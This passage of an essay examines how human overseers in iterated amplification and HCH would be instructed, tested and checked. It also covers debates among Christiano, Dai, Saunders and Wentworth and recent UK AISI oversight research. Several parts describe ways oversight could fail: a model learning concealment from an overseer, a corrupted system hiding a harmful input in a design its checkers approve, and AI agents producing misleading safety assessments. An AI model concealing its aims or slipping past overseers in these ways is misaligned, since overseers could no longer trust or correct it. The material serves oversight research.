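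Random slips and errors in the instructions affect training differently. In the reshuffling puzzle, if an overseer makes a random slip in one answer in twenty, the model still trains on nineteen good examples for every bad one and may learn the right rule. But if the instructions left out the extra reshuffling for odd numbers, every example with an odd number above one would be wrong in the same way, and the model would learn the mistake.

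Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, set out to study this. He planned to take the program from the 2018 experiments, make its overseer fail some of the time, measure how often the whole system failed as a result, and then repeat the work with reinforcement learning. He wanted to find out when amplification and distillation raise the failure rate and when they lower it, and so whether the method needs a separate safeguard such as voting. Möhn reported first experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks, but he left alignment research in 2020 with the larger project unfinished. His design is still useful, particularly if a team uses it to compare random failures with failures that follow a rule.

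Some overseers may also be careless or have aims of their own. A commenter warned Christiano that an overseer might think a different message would do more good than a direct answer, and give the direct answer only to keep the job. A model that learned from this person might learn the concealment too.

Christiano doesn't see this as a major problem. He expects overseers to work in a supervised process, where researchers coach contractors and discuss difficult cases with them. The contractors don't need to be very creative or wise, and they make few value judgements. He accepts that they sometimes do sloppy work and that their errors can be worse than random, but he thinks a team can monitor this. He also thinks most such errors wouldn't combine to produce a system that pursues large-scale aims of its own. He worries more about answers that a model has optimised so heavily that they cause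 an overseer to act harmfully.

The commenter replied that anyone who can answer in free text makes an implicit value judgement with every answer. Christiano's argument is also mainly about catastrophe. Careless overseers could still produce a useless transit report, and his confidence that a team would notice depends on the team checking.

### Running a test

A team with a draft manual for the transit overseers and a set of past projects whose final costs it knows could start with a small pilot. Before hiring strangers, Reiter and a colleague, Craig Thomson, had friends and co-workers try their instructions for marking factual errors, and used the results to simplify the task. When people will work together for a long time, Reiter recommends refining the task with them. But overseers who helped to write a manual know more than it contains, so the team also needs to test it on newcomers who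 have only the text.

The next step is to measure agreement, allowing for chance. Suppose that two overseers decide whether each of 100 subquestions makes sense on its own. Each accepts 90 of them, and they agree on 86. That sounds good, but two people who accepted 90 per cent at random would agree on 82 per cent, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

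κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Here each overseer rejected ten subquestions, but only three were the same, so the overseers have not yet learned from the manual how to recognise a bad subquestion.

The team can then compare the trees' answers with the known costs and trace each wrong answer down to the first step that went wrong. Ought asked judges to explain every judgment in writing, which makes it easier to tell a slip from a misreading. If several people misread the same sentence, the team should rewrite it. If they understood the manual but lacked a fact, either somebody higher in the tree should have passed it on or the rules prevented them from doing so.

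After revising the manual, the team needs new questions and, if possible, new people. Some of Ought's participants judged several steps of the same argument, so they might have known more than they were supposed to. Ought asked them about this and excluded the affected judgments. It also made small changes to its instructions while collecting data, and later recommended settling more of the design in advance. For the final test, the transit team should settle the wording and the scoring rule before anyone sees a question.

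This test is too small to rule out rare failures. If overseers fail on 1 per cent of questions, they have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 questions without a failure. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. That might be enough for a small team, but a tree of a thousand overseers could still contain nearly ten failures. Equally good evidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million questions, or 25 working years at a minute each.

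Overseers may also drift from the manual as they develop shortcuts. The team can hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and compare the results from month to month. It should add new hidden questions after each round of training, because the new assistant's mistakes may be harder to spot than the ones the overseers practised on.

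## Whether writing the instructions is separate alignment research

Writing an overseer's manual may be like writing a call centre manual, which a company can draft, test on new staff and revise without doing research. In that case, a team can wait until the training system is ready and give the job to a good technical writer. But if writing the manual requires working out how a very large group can reason safely, iterated amplification can't achieve much until someone solves that problem.

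Saunders leans towards the second view. He thinks that specifying restrictions such as the ban on arbitrary programs could take significant additional alignment work if the system is to remain highly capable.

The condition about capability matters most here. A one-line instruction to answer only arithmetic questions would make the tree harmless, but every exception that makes it more useful needs its own safety argument. The transit overseers can't do much without a spreadsheet, so the team might allow formulas. A large enough set of formulas can perform a computation that no overseer follows, so the team would limit their number. That limit would rule out the city's model of passenger numbers, and the team would then have to decide whether the model is safe. Saunders's claim depends on useful work needing many such exceptions. If overseers could manage with a few tools that a team can check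 in an afternoon, a short list of bans would be enough.

### Solving the problems in advance

Dai said that with lookup tables, researchers would again have to solve every problem of reasoning in advance. The same is true of a manual, to the extent that the people who follow it are only unpacking a table too large to write down. Another reader of Saunders's account said that both options sound like "good old-fashioned AI", the early approach of writing out a machine's reasoning as explicit rules, and thought HCH had not made the alignment problem much simpler.

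Saunders accepts much of this. He describes amplification with low-bandwidth overseers as people working out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learning that reasoning. But he thinks the problem could be easier than formal research on AI reasoning, though still tricky. The goal of formal research is a short specification, whereas a table can be enormous, and people who follow a manual can correct some of its mistakes. Restricting overseers to small inputs protects them against attacks, but he concedes that it also leaves them little opportunity to notice and correct mistakes in the manual.

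A hundred-page manual holds about 50,000 words, while a table with 100 million entries of twenty words each holds two billion, or about 40,000 times as many. The manual's readers supply the difference from what they already know. For construction costs, a team can reasonably rely on that knowledge, because engineers have long made such estimates and can compare them with the final bills. Nobody has a similar record of overseers recognising plans that would take control away from a user, so the manual has to explain more of that reasoning. Dai's objection is strongest if most of the reasoning is of this unfamiliar kind.

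### Why keep the person at all

An overseer may not have enough time or context to notice that a request is ambiguous. For Saunders, the test is whether a community of AI researchers, with a long time to think, could train somebody who has only fifteen minutes, along with a group of assistants, to find the ambiguity, rather than whether that person would find it unaided. He thought this might be possible because the overseers need to handle only a finite core of queries, so researchers can do much of the thinking beforehand.

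Dai could only imagine such training amounting to "execute this hand-coded algorithm". Overseers who see too little to use their own understanding of people become what he called "human transistors", carrying out mechanical steps. Researchers who can write steps that model a user and detect ambiguity could run those steps on a computer instead.

If the city asks for the cheapest way to finish a line by 2030, one plan might leave out the lifts at three stations. A manual might include this rule: "List the groups of people who use stations. For each group, ask whether the plan makes any station unusable for them. If it does, consult the city." An overseer who sees a few words at a time can follow this rule, but so could a short program that sends the same questions to the same assistants. Whoever wrote the rule did the important work by thinking of passengers who need lifts. An overseer who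 reads the whole plan might notice the missing lifts without any rule, but the team can't be sure of that in advance.

Dai's conclusion follows only if restricting a person to small inputs removes nearly everything they could add. Christiano doubts this, because he thinks even people restricted to rather small inputs have much more expressive power than anything hand-coded. A person can respond sensibly to many millions of short questions without anyone writing down how.

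### Making a slow algorithm competitive

In his main reply, however, Christiano accepts that researchers might write the algorithm themselves. The algorithm might work but be exponentially slow, and amplification could then turn it into a competitive one.

For example, suppose the city has sixty possible station sites and wants the best set it can afford. A simple rule always finds it: for the next undecided site, ask for the best affordable plan that includes the site and the best one that leaves it out, then keep the better of the two. Each site doubles the number of possible plans, so there are 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need more than 36,000 years. With amplification, the model first learns to answer when only one site is undecided, then two, and so on. At every stage, the overseer asks just two questions per example. The overseer can be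 a program, as it was in the 2018 experiments. This is much faster than checking every plan, but unlike the rule, the trained model may not find the best one.

Dai answered that this leaves no need for a human overseer. He added that researchers could then use any approximation method suited to the algorithm, and that many problems have their own specialised methods. Christiano agreed that another method would be a fine replacement if it could compete with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by rewarding them, but he didn't know of one. He argued that an approximation can match a powerful technique only if it uses that technique's power, and he didn't expect the form of the algorithm to suggest how to do so.

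Christiano conceded a good deal to Saunders. He estimated that, if iterated amplification works at all, there is about a 50 per cent chance that researchers will first have to discover an explicit algorithm for safe reasoning, which amplification can then speed up.

He said he would be much more supportive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its formal research on AI reasoning, if he thought it was making the best possible progress towards such an algorithm. He didn't think decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was a good place to start. He thought a successful system would need to be able to defer such questions, so researchers should work on how it can do that and on how anyone makes progress in philosophy.

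His reply also depends on researchers being able to recognise a correct algorithm even when it would take too much computation to run. They can prove that the station rule finds the best plan if "best" means the highest score on some agreed measure. To prove that an algorithm keeps users in control, they would first need a precise definition of corrigibility, which Christiano didn't have.

### A small core that grows

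Christiano hopes that researchers can start with a small core of reasoning, which is much less than a complete algorithm. The core has to stay safe and become more competent as more copies work together, but it can start out poor at modelling users and noticing ambiguity. It could consist of explicit rules or be implicit in how a particular person answers questions.

Instructions based on such a core wouldn't need a rule about lifts. They might tell overseers to ask what else a request could mean, what evidence they have about the user, and what they would lose by asking for clarification. A small tree would answer these questions badly, but the answers would improve as the tree grew.

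Researchers could use questions with known answers to check whether competence grows. The safety requirement is harder to test. A small tree may be too weak to work against its user effectively, in which case its good behaviour is only weak evidence that a larger tree would behave well.

Dai asked whether anyone could resolve the disagreement without building such an AI and seeing what happened. He expected that clear results would take much more amplification than a project like Ought could manage. Christiano listed what he hoped to see before anyone built very powerful AI:

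- a clearer understanding of corrigibility
- significant progress towards a core that researchers could begin to test
- experiments that show how complex tasks split into simpler ones, and where the splits might introduce harmful optimisation
- amplification applied to parts of the alignment problem, such as making systems more reliable.

All four items are research, and the first three are largely about what overseers should do. Christiano also saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the pure version of his approach.

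Dai worried about how the system would behave before it became competent. Christiano replied that it could admit ignorance or pass a question to another process. But Dai pointed out that it needs some judgement to decide when to do either, and a core that starts out poor at noticing ambiguity may also be poor at noticing its own ignorance.

Christiano has to assume that a safe core exists and that competence can grow from it. In his original objection, Dai assumed that a corrigible system needs roughly human skill at modelling people from the start. Once Christiano dropped that requirement, Dai wrote that he had no strong intuition about whether researchers could find a core without writing it by hand. Christiano thought they would learn more by trying to build one than by comparing intuitions.

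### The unstated list

Wentworth noticed that whenever somebody raises a problem with HCH, its defenders reply that the people in the tree can do something about it, such as checking each other's work or asking about ambiguous wording. He thinks these answers imply a "giant unstated list" of things that people must do for HCH to work. He wants to see the whole list in advance, because people don't reliably think of the right questions as they go.

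He doesn't think researchers can get the list by asking HCH for it. The people in the tree would first have to know which questions would produce a complete list, and anyone they asked would face the same problem. Some judgements also can't be delegated. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake in some field probably can't identify someone who can.

A commenter, apparently Joe Collman, replied that of course there is such a list, and that this is why the system includes a human. If researchers could specify every requirement in advance, they probably wouldn't need the human. He thought they should specify and check some requirements but were unlikely to find them all. People had so far found an answer to every problem, so he was "pretty confident" that a hand-picked team with good tools, a couple of weeks and access to HCH would find answers at least as good. He would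 have liked more certainty but didn't think anyone could have it about a system that relies on people.

The commenter and Dai both think that complete instructions would make the human unnecessary. Dai concludes that researchers may as well write the program, while the commenter concludes that they should leave the instructions incomplete and choose the humans well. The commenter's approach would require selecting and preparing those humans, which is still research if nobody knows how to do it for this kind of work.

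Wentworth replied that watching the system run can't justify the commenter's confidence. If the people in the tree fail to ask an important question, an observer who doesn't know the question won't notice. A report on design B that omits the river crossing looks complete to a team that has never heard of the river. Wentworth concluded that a team that can't work out the requirements beforehand shouldn't expect to work them out with HCH's help. He accepted that the same argument applies to people's own reasoning, but they have no alternative to relying on their own reasoning.

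He makes a useful exception for questions whose answers the observer already knows. If overseers keep underestimating the cost of past projects, the team learns that the manual is missing something, even if they don't yet know what.

A team could estimate how many requirements are missing with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one group lists 40 requirements for a safe tree, another lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's requirements, so it probably found about half of all the requirements, which puts the total at about 100. Together, the groups have found 70, so about 30 are missing. The method assumes that the groups overlook different things. Researchers who have read the same papers are likely to overlook the same things, so the true number missing would probably be higher.

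Wentworth also compares instructions in organisations to laws. Legislators can't write rules that settle every strange case, so judges have to fill the gaps. This partly supports the commenter, since courts routinely work with incomplete laws. But litigants can appeal, and legislators can change a law after a bad decision. An incomplete manual is much safer if somebody can notice and reverse its failures than if one failure could be permanent.

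The commenter was less confident about systems that a team could actually train. He suggested that HCH could pass a question unaltered to something like a scientific community, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other, instead of splitting it first. Such structures would be too elaborate for iterated amplification. Wentworth added that even an unaltered question imperfectly expresses what somebody wants, and that software engineers often hear a whole problem explained and still build the wrong thing.

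If the commenter was Collman, he was defending HCH against one objection without expecting much from this kind of research. Collman, who works on technical governance at MIRI, says he may be wrong, but he doesn't expect research on debate, or on scalable oversight more generally, to do much to reduce existential risk from AI. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge.

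### Using one overseer to build another

Researchers may not have to write the hardest instructions themselves. In the discussion of Saunders's two kinds of overseer, a participant proposed first training a system with high-bandwidth overseers, then using it to construct the core of reasoning for low-bandwidth ones. The first system could also act directly as the low-bandwidth overseer. The proposal would help if the low-bandwidth design could work but people weren't clever enough to create it unaided.

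Another participant asked how this would avoid the security problems of high-bandwidth oversight. One answer was that the first system would run for less time and read fewer inputs. A team might also be able to check a low-bandwidth overseer it couldn't have designed. The objection was that a corrupted system could hide the harmful input in its design and corrupt the people who checked it.

The reply gave a numerical example in which a high-bandwidth tree of 10²⁰ overseers might be very likely to fail, while a tree of 10¹⁵ might not fail and might still be large enough to design the second system. Majority voting could produce such a gap. If five copies answer each question and each copy fails independently one time in a million, the chance that at least three fail on the same question is about 10⁻¹⁷. The chance of any bad majority is then about 1 per cent across 10¹⁵ questions, but across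 10²⁰ questions there would be about a thousand bad majorities. However, voting protects only against chance failures, and the objection was about an attack.

Checking the finished design is also difficult. Suppose the first system writes a table of 10⁸ entries and the team inspects 3,000 at random without finding a fault. That is good evidence that fewer than one entry in a thousand is faulty, but the table could still contain up to 100,000 faulty entries, and an attacker might need only one.

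In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage anything. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Writing an overseer's manual fits this description well, because there is no clear standard to check a manual against and a persuasive one may be wrong.

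One possible remedy they name is splitting such tasks into parts that people can supervise more easily. But they warn that existing protocols may not work, because these protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose five assistants each report that design B is affordable, and each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, five independent reports would make the claim 99.6 per cent likely. If all five rely on the same survey of past projects, they provide no more evidence than one report, and the claim is only 75 per cent likely. An overseer who sees only five short answers can't tell whether they are independent.

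The proposal therefore has to assume that a tree can be clever enough to design a safe overseer before it becomes large enough to fail, and that people can recognise a good design. It also needs a manual for the first overseers, who would be doing alignment research, though this manual could be less demanding because it has to work only for that task and for a limited time.

### Current work on human judgement

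The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a research agenda for its Alignment Team in May 2025. One of its open problems is how to design the process by which people judge subclaims during debate training, since their verdicts determine the rewards. UK AISI asks researchers to propose and test designs, which is very close to asking them for overseer instructions.

The agenda treats systematic human error as a separate problem. Irving, the institute's chief scientist, says it matters for amplification as well as debate. He describes both as evaluating a huge computation without carrying out every branch. Researchers then have to show that the full computation would be safe even with small changes, and that training produces something close to it. Systematic human bias can make the first part fail, regardless of training. He calls this a big issue, particularly because many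 organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for rules that tolerate such errors. He assumes people answer some unknown fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that these may be the worst possible questions to get wrong. If both sides have unlimited computing power, a debater defending a claim should be able to win only if some argument for it would survive those errors.

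Suppose an estimate for design B depends on 100 human judgements, and ε is 1 per cent. If all 100 have to be right, one wrong judgement ruins the estimate, so the system should report that it is uncertain. If the estimate depends on a majority of 100 comparisons, and 60 support it, one error makes no difference, because it would take eleven to reverse the majority.

Researchers taking this approach limit how much damage the items missing from Wentworth's list can do, instead of trying to complete the list. But they still need to know roughly how large ε is. Dai asked how an experiment could measure it when many of the important questions have no known true answers to compare with the human ones. Wentworth had raised the same difficulty about watching HCH run.

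Other questions on the institute's lists are practical. *Cognitive Science*, part of UK AISI's research agenda for its Alignment Project grants, covers whether judges do better if they discuss an answer first, how much time they should take, and whether they trust AI assistants too much or too little. It also calls for testing prover-estimator debate with human participants and trying to reproduce the benefits of cross-examination. Several of these experiments could directly change the instructions in a manual for overseers.

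Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies in which simple oversight protocols seemed to help people check an AI model's work. They report in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that part of the success probably came from people knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so instructions that work with current models may work less well with later ones.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue for a research programme on human supervision. They identify five bottlenecks: biased judgement that varies with context, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check answers. A manual could help with biased judgement and limited attention, for example by standardising questions and limiting the length of shifts. It can't settle whose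 values should count or give a judge years of expertise.

Funding for alignment research has grown. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that the Alignment Project would fund 60 projects and that its total funding had reached £27 million. Irving and others from the institute's Alignment Team have since helped to found a research organisation, Resolution, which announced a grant of up to $160 million in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Both sums cover much more than human oversight (the Alignment Project also supports learning theory, for instance), so they don't show how much will go to work on overseers.

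These agendas support Saunders's claim that deciding what people should do is an alignment research problem, but most of their questions about people concern judging answers. Neither of the institute's lists includes developing a core of reasoning or writing a manual for splitting questions, so someone preparing overseers for imitative amplification would still have to do much of that work themselves.
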